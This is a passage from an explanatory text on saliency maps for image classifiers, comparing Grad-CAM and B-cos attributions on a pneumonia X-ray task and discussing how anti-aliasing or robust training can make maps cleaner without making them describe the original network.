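Coarse maps benefit in the same way. Grad-CAM makes a low-resolution map from the last convolution. On the pneumonia task, its map for the ResNet50 with ASAP reached an overlap of 22.9, compared with 9.6 for the same network's B-cos map. However, Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the computation, while the B-cos map covers all of it.

The B-cos maps were exact both before and after anti-aliasing, because their contributions add up to the class score in both cases. The new layers could not make the maps more faithful in that sense, but they changed the network into one whose map is easier to read. This helps a hospital that uses the anti-aliased network, but if a hospital still uses the original, the clean map describes a different classifier from the one it runs.

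Böhle and colleagues found a case where faithfulness and plausibility clearly conflict. Some of their B-cos networks had learned to use the borders of the image to add a constant amount to every class score. The maps correctly highlighted the borders, but this made the maps harder for people to interpret. Böhle and colleagues also note that their test with several photographs penalizes a map for showing small contributions from the wrong photograph, even if those contributions are real.

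Training a network differently can likewise make its saliency maps cleaner by changing what the network uses. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which combines adversarial training with smoothing of the feature maps, cites evidence that robust networks rely more on shape and that this can give their saliency maps more structure. Such a map may accurately explain the robust network but still be misleading about an ordinary one.

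*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) calls for testing what a model relies on by changing its input, because attractive maps can fail to reflect the model. For the X-ray networks, one could erase the highlighted parts of the lung and check whether the predicted probability of pneumonia falls more than it does after erasing equally large areas elsewhere. The unmodified and anti-aliased networks would each need their own test.
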